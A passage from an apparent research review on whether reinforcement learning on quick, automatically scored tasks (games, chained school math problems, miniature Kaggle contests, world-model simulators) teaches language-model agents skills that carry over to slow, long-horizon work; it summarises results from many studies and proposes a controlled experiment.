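Here A is how much better the player did than usual. GPT-4 reads the player's reasoning and assigns the other two numbers. φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it develops during the game. A player who wins by listing the cases and computing an expected value gets full credit for the win, while one who wins by remembering that a king beats a queen gets little credit.

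After this training, the model's score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 3.3% to 13.3% on the 2025 one. Each competition has 30 problems, so the model solved three more on each. It also gained about 10 points on a programming test, reaching 77.9%. The original model scored 50% on the AMC 2023 competition. Self-play rewarded only by the results of the games lowered that score to 45%, and adding the ratings raised it to 60%.

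The ratings therefore seem to matter a great deal, which makes it hard to credit the games alone. They in effect gave the model information about which kinds of reasoning are useful outside games. Each training run also took about 30 GPU-hours and required about $100 of GPT-4 ratings. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, the ratings cost more than all the other computing, so tic-tac-toe was no longer cheap to evaluate relative to running the agent.

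A model can get better at a game without reasoning better about it. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chess. They first trained it to imitate about 120 million tokens of chess data, then used reinforcement learning on tasks such as picking the best of five moves. Their best model beat gpt-oss-120b, a far larger open model, on several chess tests but did poorly in complete games against OpenAI's o3. The tests covered only chess, so they don't measure transfer to other subjects.

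One version of the model learned to name the best move immediately before it was trained with reinforcement learning. That training improved its moves, but its written reasoning was often unrelated to the move it played. Another version, which had first learned from sequences of several moves, played about as well, and its reasoning was mostly consistent with its moves. In the first version, the written reasoning probably didn't cause the improvement in play, so there is little reason to expect it to help with other tasks.

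### What changes inside the model

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied this problem by examining the networks themselves. They chose tic-tac-toe because it has only 5,478 possible positions, so a program can work out the best move in each. They used reinforcement learning to train three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose that move. Before this training, the models succeeded at most 8% of the time, even when forced to use the correct answer format. Afterwards, they succeeded 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and the set-up.

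Nagar and Tan then used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, to see how the best model organised the positions. In a middle layer, training made positions from different stages of the game 8.5 times more clearly separated, but the stage is obvious from the number of pieces on the board. Strategic situations, such as having to block a winning move, remained poorly separated, and so did positions that are not reflections or rotations of one another. Simple classifiers trained to read such information directly from the network did no better after reinforcement learning than before. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to rely more on what the prompt already stated, without acquiring new strategic concepts.

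The models' behaviour supports this interpretation. The best model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a diagram of text characters instead of describing it in sentences. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only slightly more than half the time.

But the models hadn't just memorised positions, because they learned almost as well when no test board was a rotation or reflection of a training board. A model might also get better at using a concept without representing it more clearly. Nagar and Tan themselves found that the models internally distinguished impossible boards perfectly yet played on them as if they were possible. A network can therefore contain information that doesn't affect its choices, and training could teach it to use that information. The study covers only very small models, one very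 small game and a fixed list of concepts. It shows that success at a training game is poor evidence of general reasoning, but it doesn't disprove the transfer that others measured.

### Adding abilities or drawing them out

If reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model uses what it already has, its successes depend on what pretraining supplied. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

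1 − (1 − p)^k

*Pass@k* is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@256 of 92%. If reinforcement learning raises that chance to 50%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%. A large rise in pass@256 would mean that the model can now solve problems it could almost never solve before.

Yue and colleagues found no such rise in mathematics, programming or visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within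 256 attempts. The original models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already produce them.

With so many attempts, the original models could have guessed the right answers, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. In one set, the original model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems. The researchers also found that imitating a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve. This fits the puzzle study, in which imitation alone added seven points.

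The puzzle study conflicts with these findings in one respect, because ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score with 32 attempts from 23% to 29%. But 32 attempts may be too few to tell, since the original models in the other study sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

Pass@k is a good way to find out where an ability came from, but a poor way to judge whether an agent can do a slow job. It counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and nobody can found the same company 256 times and keep the best result. A manager who finds a workable strategy in 1% of attempts can't run a company, but one who finds it half the time might. Reinforcement learning that only makes a rare success common could therefore determine whether an agent is useful for such work, even if pretraining supplied the underlying ability.

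Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. Because commercial models' exact training data is unknown, they pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct.

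On new stories of the same length, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But when the model practised on stories with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose even on stories with 15 to 20 operations, where the original model almost always failed. Practice added abilities when the stories were just beyond what the model could reliably solve, which is relevant to attempts to build long tasks by chaining short problems together.

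A second experiment varied the pretraining data. The same arithmetic problems could be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pretraining, the model saw problems of all lengths in one setting but only two-step problems in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, reinforcement learning did not make the model competent in it. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-step problems in that setting.

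A little reading can therefore determine whether later practice works. An internet-trained model has read a lot about running companies, so it may have what it needs to benefit from practice. But this experiment doesn't show that practising one kind of task is enough to learn another, because the model practised in both settings. An agent trained only on fast tasks would be like a model that practised only in the zoo setting and was then tested in the school setting.

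### Why pretraining confuses the evidence

Pretraining text records what people learned from slow experience. Suppose a model trained on games gets better at running a simulated shop and stops relying on a single cheap supplier. It may have learned from the games to plan for things going wrong. Or it may have read hundreds of accounts of suppliers failing during pretraining, and learned from the games only to think about what it knows before acting. Its score would improve in both cases, so the improvement doesn't show that training on fast-to-evaluate tasks alone is enough.

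Comparing the trained model with the original accounts for what the original could already do, but the remaining gain may still depend on knowledge that the original had learned from human writing and didn't use. Human experience also entered some of these experiments through other models trained on human writing. The puzzle study used DeepSeek's solutions, the Snake experiment used GPT-4o's hints, and the poker experiment used GPT-4's ratings of the players.

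The agents in XLand, AdA and Kinetix were not trained on text, so text pretraining cannot explain their results. However, they showed no transfer outside their simulators. In the experiments described here, every model that showed wider transfer from fast tasks had first been trained on an enormous amount of text.

A developer trying to build AGI can use the internet's text anyway, and so has no practical reason to care whether a model's abilities come from that text or from practice on fast tasks. The distinction matters for the claim that fast tasks would be enough by themselves, and for work that people have rarely written about, such as managing a kind of business that has only just appeared. A model should do badly at such work if fast practice mainly helps it use what it has read, and much better if fast practice builds general skills.

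### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could separate these explanations by extending the method of Zhang and colleagues. They would invent two worlds and generate all the pretraining text themselves. One world would contain puzzles that give a score immediately. In the other, the agent would run a shop under invented rules, and the damage from a bad decision would appear only after several hundred steps. The simulated shop could still run in seconds, because the experiment needs many steps between a decision and its consequences, not a long wait.

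Every model would train on enough text about the shop to understand its language and controls. The share of text describing how earlier shopkeepers' decisions turned out would be 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, depending on the model. Neutral text would make up the difference, so that all models trained on the same amount. Some copies of each model would then receive no reinforcement learning, some would receive it only on the puzzles, and others would receive it in the shop with the same amount of compute.

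All the models would then run new shops. Let S(r, practice) be the average score of models whose text contained a share r of shopkeepers' records. The benefit of practising on puzzles is

G(r) = S(r, puzzles) − S(r, none)

If G(0) is clearly positive and about as large as G(10%), puzzles build an ability that works without records of slow experience. If G(0) is near zero but G(10%) is large, puzzles mainly help the model use those records. The difference S(0, shop) − S(0, puzzles) would then measure how much slow practice adds when the model has no records to read.

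The test should also let each model run several shops in a row and remember the results, as AdA did with its trials. A model that has read no records can't know the invented rules at first, and neither could a person, so the model's rate of improvement matters more than its first score. Failure to improve by the tenth shop would show that the model lacks the ability to learn.

This experiment would need little compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so pretraining a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Five runs at each of the four levels would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/80,000 of Ord's estimate for pretraining o3. Reinforcement learning would add to this total. The repeated runs would show how much results vary by chance, which the comparison between games and mathematics could not.

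The main weakness is the size of the models. If puzzles didn't help, a model with 100 million parameters might be too small to learn anything so general. A larger version could use ordinary internet text with accounts of business removed before pretraining. No filter would remove them all, because novels, news reports and family letters also describe what happens to people who run shops. The remaining accounts would make training on puzzles look more sufficient than it is, so a failure to transfer in this version would be more informative than a success.

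## Experiments on moving from short tasks to long ones

Running a company consists largely of short tasks, such as reading a contract, setting a price or answering a complaint, and an agent can practise most of these quickly. If an agent that does each task well can also run the company well, training on fast tasks might be enough to prepare it for slow ones. Researchers have tested this by joining short problems into long ones and by letting agents work for more and more steps.

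### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a task has h steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

p^h

At 99% per step, that is 37% for a task of 100 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

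H = ln s / ln p

At a success rate s of 50%, an agent that is 99% accurate per step can complete tasks of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete tasks of 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long. This favours training on fast tasks, because it most directly improves accuracy on single steps.

The formula underestimates an agent's success on long tasks if the agent can notice and correct its mistakes, and overestimates it if long tasks require skills that short ones don't.

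### Chains of school problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, tested the formula with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They joined problems into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. One of their chains has three problems:

1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. How much does she earn?
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times the first answer. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. How much more does she need?
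3. James writes a letter to each of two friends twice a week. The number of pages in each letter is the second answer. How many pages does he write in a year?

Weng earns $10, so the wallet costs $100. Betty has $50 and receives $45, so she needs another $5. James then writes 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040 pages, and a program checks only this last number.

The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, has 3 billion parameters and solved 82.79% of single problems. The formula predicts 68.54% for chains of two problems, but the model scored 35.06%. For chains of five, the formula predicts 39%, and the model scored 3.57%.

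Motwani and colleagues explain the shortfall with a second factor, σⱼ, which measures how reliably the model keeps track of the work so far. The chance of getting step j right, after getting all the earlier ones right, is p × σⱼ. The score on chains of two implies that σ₂ is about 0.51. In one failure, the model correctly worked out that a man had paid $20 and should have used 20 as the number of gallons of root beer in the next problem. It used 5 instead and answered −20 instead of 25.

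Inserting an earlier answer into a problem can replace the original number with a larger or more awkward one. This could make the problem harder even on its own, so part of the shortfall may be unrelated to length.

### Four ways to train

The researchers then compared four ways of training the model by reinforcement learning, with the same total compute for each. The model practised on single problems only, on chains of five only, on a random mixture of lengths, or on a curriculum. The curriculum consisted of 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to five. The table gives the percentage of new chains that each version solved.

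| Training | One problem | Chains of two | Chains of three | Chains of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 3.57 |
| Single problems only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 3.87 |
| Chains of five only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 1.49 |
| Random mixture | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 9.82 |

Training on single problems improved the model's accuracy on single problems but barely changed it on chains. Training on chains of five helped with chains of two, but the model solved so few of the long chains that it had few successes to learn from. Only the curriculum helped at every length. It also raised accuracy on chains of eight, which the model had never trained on, from zero to 2.22%.

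On chains of six to eight problems, the model trained with the curriculum stayed well ahead of the original model even when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that such leads usually disappear with that many attempts. The curriculum result agrees better with Zhang and colleagues' findings on arithmetic stories, where practice added abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for the model.

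Even so, most of the shortfall remained after the curriculum. For an accuracy of 85.97% per problem, the formula predicts 47% accuracy on chains of five, almost five times what the model achieved.

The curriculum also improved results on math problems that nobody had divided into steps. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after training on single problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, it rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9%. The AIME gain is fewer than two problems out of 30, though the scores are averaged over 32 attempts. On propositional logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas training on single problems reduced it to 12.4%.

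A larger model benefited less from training on chains of problems. Motwani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chains of harder problems, and its accuracy on chains of four rose from 26.0% to 31.4%. Training on single problems alone produced more than half of that gain, raising accuracy to 29.0%. Training on short tasks may therefore improve performance on long ones more in more capable models, but one comparison can't establish that.

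Shorter problems could partly replace long ones in training. When shorter problems replaced 75 of the 100 chains of four in the training set, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 15.5% of chains of four, compared with 16.6% with all 100, but it had to train on about a third more tokens. A developer with few long tasks could make a similar trade, at least where the short tasks are pieces of the long ones.

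### Operations on lists and trees

A later experiment found the same pattern in a different kind of problem. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list. They trained one version on single operations and another on sequences of them. They gave both the same number of updates and averaged three runs of each.

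Practising single operations helped slightly with sequences that repeated one operation, but little or not at all with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The hardest tasks required the model to work along several branches and then combine the results. The version trained on single operations had nearly perfect scores on those operations, but its scores on the hardest tasks soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Practising sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved it on single operations.

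Sequences give a model more work per update, so the two versions probably used different amounts of compute. That could explain some of the difference, but not why a model that performs every operation correctly still fails when it has to combine them.

### Why a curriculum can be so much cheaper

Motwani and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many episodes each method needs. With a reward only for the final answer, the strength of the learning signal relative to its noise is proportional to N × s, where N is the number of episodes in each update and s is the chance that the model gets a whole chain right. If the model gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step chain about once in a million attempts, and each further step halves that rate. The number of episodes needed per update therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

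A curriculum avoids this by adding one step at a time. To finish with a success rate of c on chains of H steps, the model moves on once it gets the newest step right with probability 1 − ε, where

ε ≈ −ln c / H

To succeed 50% of the time on a 20-step task, the model has to get each step right about 96.6% of the time. Near that accuracy, it rarely fails at the newest step after getting the earlier ones right, so each update needs enough episodes to include some of those failures. The number of episodes needed per update grows only in proportion to the number of steps, H. Total training then grows polynomially with H instead of exponentially, much as it would if the model received a reward for each step.

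The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model has one set of parameters for solving single problems and a separate set for each position in the chain, so practice on short chains can't improve σ for later positions.
- At the start, the chance of getting a step right stays within fixed limits above 0 and below 1, however late the step comes.
- The model doesn't forget earlier skills, and it continues to learn at a reasonable rate as it approaches the target for each step.
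- A chain of any length has a final answer that a program can check, and the model earns the reward only if every step is correct.

The theorem's assumption of separate parameters already implies that short practice is insufficient, so the theorem can't be evidence for that claim. Real networks use the same parameters at every position. The theory also doesn't explain the results of the random mixture. It implies that a mixture of five lengths should take about five times as long as the curriculum, but in the experiment the mixture made the model much worse than it was before training.

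The assumption that a long task divides into subtasks with their own correct scores is the most restrictive one for real work. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) points out that long tasks outside the laboratory usually don't divide this way. It proposes a way to reward segments of the model's reasoning when only the final answer is checkable. On artificial mathematics problems, several methods did about equally well at the easiest level, but the new method did clearly better at the hardest. Rewarding only final answers can also fail because a model may reach a correct answer through bad steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows that whether such training teaches correct steps depends on the structure of the problem and on what the model could do beforehand.

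### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To find out why accuracy falls on long tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that was difficult only because of its length and required no planning or knowledge of facts. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

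Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but by turn 15, fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. If it had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes by then, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

The researchers suspected that models imitate their own errors and tested this by editing the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

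Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, but their reasoning from earlier turns is also removed from the record, which could also prevent the problem. Deleting old turns helped ordinary models too, so managing the record better can replace some of the training.

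Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't add more than six. If the reasoning models' reinforcement learning consisted mostly of short problems, it transferred well to long calculations. The companies haven't published enough detail about their training tasks to confirm that the problems were mostly short.

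Irrelevant information can cause failures that look like an inability to do long tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate correct four-step sequences of operations on tables. It then completed all 20 new four-step tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next step, it completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. The model could therefore carry out the steps but couldn't pick out the relevant information. Hiding the other tables partly did this for it, so the result doesn't show that the model could complete long tasks alone. A model with 27 billion parameters and no special training completed 16 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks with every table visible.

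These studies identify several causes of failure on long tasks, but they don't provide a formula to replace p^h. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, no theory can yet predict how performance declines with task length.

### Agents with growing limits

An agent that uses tools or explores a simulated world has no fixed chain of problems, but developers can still build a curriculum by limiting how long the agent may work. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model in five kinds of environment, including websites, a crafting game and simulated science experiments. When the model was trained to answer questions with a search engine under a limit of ten turns from the start, its performance improved quickly and then collapsed. With a limit of five turns, training was stable but the model stopped improving. Raising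 the limit during training gave the best final result.

On the science tasks, the model scored 1.5% before training, 50.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 57.0% with the growing limit. On the search tasks, the scores were 18.8%, 34.0% and 38.3%. Most of the gain thus came from practice in the environment, and the growing limit added a smaller amount. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are relatively simple and digital, and that their agents still have to learn to adapt to new environments and unfamiliar tools.

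In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent on much longer tasks, in which it reads a machine-learning paper and tries to reproduce the experiments in code. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for reinforcement learning, so they stopped each attempt after two hours at first, then raised the limit to four and finally six. Another language model graded the code against a detailed list of criteria, so unfinished work could still receive a partial score.

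Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This raised its score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, from 38.6 to 55.9, and its average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 57.3 with the two-hour limit, 58.7 with four hours and 62.6 with six. Imitation therefore raised the score more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did. The comparison doesn't include a run that used the six-hour limit from the start, so it doesn't show how much raising the limit gradually helped.

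Transfer to other tasks, all of which also involved programming, was slight. The final model fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, while the version trained only by imitation fixed 304. It solved 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15.

Developers can also make a long task easier by changing what the environment tells the agent. During the first half of training in *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) added hints about what to do next. For example, a hint might tell an agent looking for equipment to enter the laboratory. In the second half, they replaced the hints with fuller descriptions, such as which part of a circuit still had no power. They then tested the agents without this help.

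The average score across two models and three training algorithms was 2.82 points higher than after training in the ordinary environments. The best result on simulated science experiments rose from 53.9% to 60.9%. But some agents became too willing to act. One model's success rate on requests that lacked necessary information fell from 41% to 34%, perhaps because the hints had taught it to proceed without asking. The method also failed in AppWorld, a harder simulation of everyday apps, where the agents never earned a reward even with help. A curriculum or a hint can make successes more common, but the agent still needs some successes to start learning.

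### Long work and late consequences

In these experiments, the agent works for longer, but its result can still be checked quickly. A program can mark the last answer in a chain of five problems as fast as the answer to one. Reproducing a paper takes the agent hours, but grading can start as soon as it stops. By contrast, choosing a supplier may take ten minutes, and the consequences may take a year to appear. None of the experiments tested how well agents learn to make that kind of decision.

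A curriculum may work less well when consequences come late. In a chain of school problems, each answer depends on the earlier ones being right, so practice on short chains always teaches something that longer chains require. But shortening a business task can teach the wrong lesson. An agent scored on its first month of profit would learn to avoid spending money on staff training, and would have to unlearn this in longer episodes. KLong's time limits could cause a mild form of this problem, because a two-hour limit discourages slow but informative experiments, although KLong's scores rose at every stage.

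These experiments are also relevant to jobs whose results take a long time to appear, since most of those jobs involve long tasks. A shop manager has to remember last month's promises to customers and use the current price list instead of an old one. If an agent can learn to keep track of such things from chains of quickly checked tasks, it won't need years of practice in a shop to learn this. It would still have to learn which early signs predict good results a year later, either from what people have written or from its own experience.

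## Experiments that replace a slow environment with a fast one

A developer can train an agent in a *stand-in environment*, a fast substitute for one that gives slow results. The stand-in might be a miniature version of the task, a physics simulation, or a neural network trained to predict how the world responds. The training is useful only if what the agent learns also works in the original environment.

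Machine-learning engineering is a convenient test of this idea because its tasks are slow enough to obstruct training, but researchers can still run them to check whether practice in a faster environment helped. An agent receives a data set and a goal, such as recognising animals in photographs, and writes a program that trains a model to do it. The usual benchmark, MLE-bench, consists of 75 past contests from the website Kaggle, and agents earn medals based on how their results compare with those of the human contestants. Tests of ordinary software run in seconds, but the agent's program takes over three minutes on average and can take hours.

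### Quick code and slow code

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) first tried training on the full-sized contests. Many computers ran the agent's programs in parallel and returned each result as soon as it was ready. On one text-classification contest, the 3-billion-parameter agent soon wrote only simple programs that ran in less than a second, although slower programs scored higher.

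Suppose the agent is equally likely to write either of two programs. The quick one takes 1 minute and scores 0.70, and the slow one takes 10 minutes and scores 0.73. If the average score so far is 0.68, the quick program is 0.02 above average and the slow one 0.05 above. In 50 minutes of computer time for each, the quick program produces 50 results and the slow one produces 5. The total push towards each program is

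quick: 50 × 0.02 = 1.0

slow: 5 × 0.05 = 0.25

Training therefore favours the quick program four to one, even though it is worse. Yang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each update by the program's running time:

quick: 50 × 1 × 0.02 = 1.0

slow: 5 × 10 × 0.05 = 2.5

The slow program is now reinforced 2.5 times as strongly as the fast one, which matches its advantage in score. In practice, the method also divides the running times by their average to keep any update from becoming too large.

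This calculation assumes that both programs get equal computer time. If each computer instead starts a new program whenever it finishes one, it will eventually complete equal numbers of both, and the correction will favour slow code too much. But the quick results still arrive first, so the agent may shift towards quick code before the slow results come in.

With the correction, the agent found a slower and better method, though its average running time still fell during training. Across 12 contests, the best of its 128 final programs scored 22% better on average than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had no such practice. But Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the agent on each contest, for one to three days, and didn't test any copy on the other contests. Their result shows that an agent can practise on tasks that take minutes, but not that it learns anything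 general from them.

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, do the reverse and charge the agent for time. A program that scores r and runs for time δ earns

r − ρδ

where ρ is the highest score per minute that the agent could achieve. Nobody knows ρ in advance, so the method estimates it from past results and updates the estimate during training. In the example, suppose the first estimate is 0. The slow program then looks better, and it earns 0.073 per minute. At that price, the slow program is worth nothing and the quick one is worth 0.627. The quick program earns 0.70 per minute, and when ρ rises to that level, the quick program remains the better choice. The agent thus learns to prefer the program that the other correction steers it away from.

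With the same time budget, this method did 19.2% better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning on 20 MLE-bench contests, after Tian and Yang excluded the contests with the largest and smallest improvements. The faster program was sometimes also more accurate. In a contest to identify who wrote spooky stories, ordinary training produced a program that took 13 seconds and had an error score of 0.727, while the new method's program took 5 seconds and scored 0.469.

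Tian and Yang also tested the method on NanoGPT, a challenge to train a small language model to a prediction error of 3.28 as quickly as possible. They report an 85.7% margin over ordinary training, measured by how far each method got below 3.28. If ordinary training had reached 3.270, for example, the new method would have reached about 3.261.

Penalizing an agent for taking time makes sense when somebody is waiting for the result. But it could train the wrong behavior for slow work such as running a company, where the best option often takes a long time.

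### Contests in miniature

Both methods keep the slow environment and change how the agent learns from it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, replaced the environment instead. They noticed that most of the running time comes from the size of the data. The 60 contests they started from had about 4 million examples each, on average. Deleting most of the examples would have made the human contestants' scores useless for comparison, and would still have left only 60 tasks. Their system, SandMLE, therefore uses language models to invent small new contests based on the old ones:

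1. One model reduces a contest to its basic structure, such as sorting images into 23 categories, some of them very rare. It then chooses a new subject, adds a difficulty such as blurred images, and makes up a hidden rule that determines the right answers.
2. Another model writes a program that generates 50 to 200 examples using this rule. The program also trains a few simple models on the examples to find out which scores are achievable.
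3. A third model writes the grader, which sets thresholds for the median and for bronze, silver and gold medals.
4. A fourth model writes the description that the agent will read.

For example, SandMLE turned a contest about recognising animals into one about classifying road damage filmed from a moving car. The new contest has 147 artificial images of road surfaces with cracks and potholes, and the blur increases from one frame to the next. Each image's label depends on measurable properties, such as contrast. SandMLE discards contests whose programs fail to run or whose thresholds are in the wrong order. Of 1,200 drafts, 912 passed these checks, and the researchers used 848 for training.

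The average running time fell from 196 seconds to 14. The data shrank far more, by a factor of about 30,000, so most of the remaining 14 seconds is probably fixed overhead such as loading software. Training consisted of 100 updates, and the agent could run code up to 20 times per episode. At the average speeds, 2,000 consecutive runs (100 × 20) take about 8 hours with the miniatures and four and a half days with the original contests. The actual time saved is probably larger, because each batch has to wait for its slowest program.

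The researchers then tested three sizes of Qwen3 model on 22 full-sized contests that they had not used to make the miniatures. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's solutions to the 60 original contests. The table shows how many contests each version won a medal in.

| Model size | Before training | After imitating Claude | After SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 5 |
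| 14 billion parameters | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion parameters | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet itself won 7 medals. Zhou and colleagues report gains over imitation of 20% to 67%, but this is a difference of only one or two medals, which could be luck. The results also depended on the software framework that organised the agent's work. With AIDE, the largest model won 3 medals both before and after training, while with AIRA it went from 4 to 6. On a separate set of 62 contests, its average ranking score (roughly the share of human contestants it beat) rose from 29% to 39% in one framework and from 26% to 29% in AIDE.

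No model did worse on these measures after SandMLE, so some of what the agents learned probably transferred. In training, they had at most 200 examples and 90 seconds for each run, whereas in the test they had full-sized data and could run code for up to four hours. They may have learned to test a program, find what is wrong with it and try again. The experiment didn't include agents trained on full-sized contests, so we can't tell how much the agents lost by training on miniatures.

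Partial credit was important too. An agent earned 30% of the maximum reward for a valid submission and more for each threshold it passed. When the researchers rewarded only gold-medal results and correct formatting, the largest model won 3 medals, the same as before training, compared with 6 when it was trained with partial credit.

### Simulators learned from recordings

SandMLE works because a language model can write down the rules of a small contest. When nobody knows an environment's rules, developers can train a neural network, called a *world model*, on recordings to predict what happens after each action. The agent then practises using these predictions.

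*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tests this approach in Minecraft with an agent called Dreamer 4. The task was to find a diamond, which requires gathering materials, making a series of tools and digging. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 never played the game during training. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model, which also predicted the rewards.

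The researchers then ran 1,000 hour-long episodes in the actual game. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Gemma 3, a pretrained model that reads images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes after the researchers trained it to imitate the same players. Practice in the world model helped most with the hardest items. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier agent that practised in the real game and found diamonds in every training run within 100 million steps. A run counted if the agent found at least one diamond, so this result isn't comparable with Dreamer 4's success rate per episode.

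The world model was accurate over short periods. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

Dreamer 4 could nevertheless do a 20-minute task because the researchers gave it a fixed list of items to obtain in order. The training also discounted later rewards so steeply that a reward a minute away counted for less than 3% of an immediate one. The agent therefore learned short skills in the simulator, while people supplied the long-term plan. The experiment is weak evidence that a learned simulator can teach an agent to run a company, because long-term planning is much of that job.

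A learned simulator can also need more computing power than the original. Dreamer 4's world model needed a high-end GPU to produce 21 frames per second, while Minecraft itself runs at 20 on far less hardware. Hafner and colleagues developed the method with robots in mind, since a half-trained robot can be dangerous and the real world has no program to copy. They trained a version on recordings of a robot, and people could use it to steer a simulated robot that picked up objects and flipped over a bowl, but they didn't train a robot in it.

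Google DeepMind's Genie 3 model generates more varied worlds than Dreamer 4's simulator. As of September 2025, however, Hafner and colleagues thought Genie 3 still had difficulty simulating the exact physics of objects and often needed too many GPUs to be practical for training.

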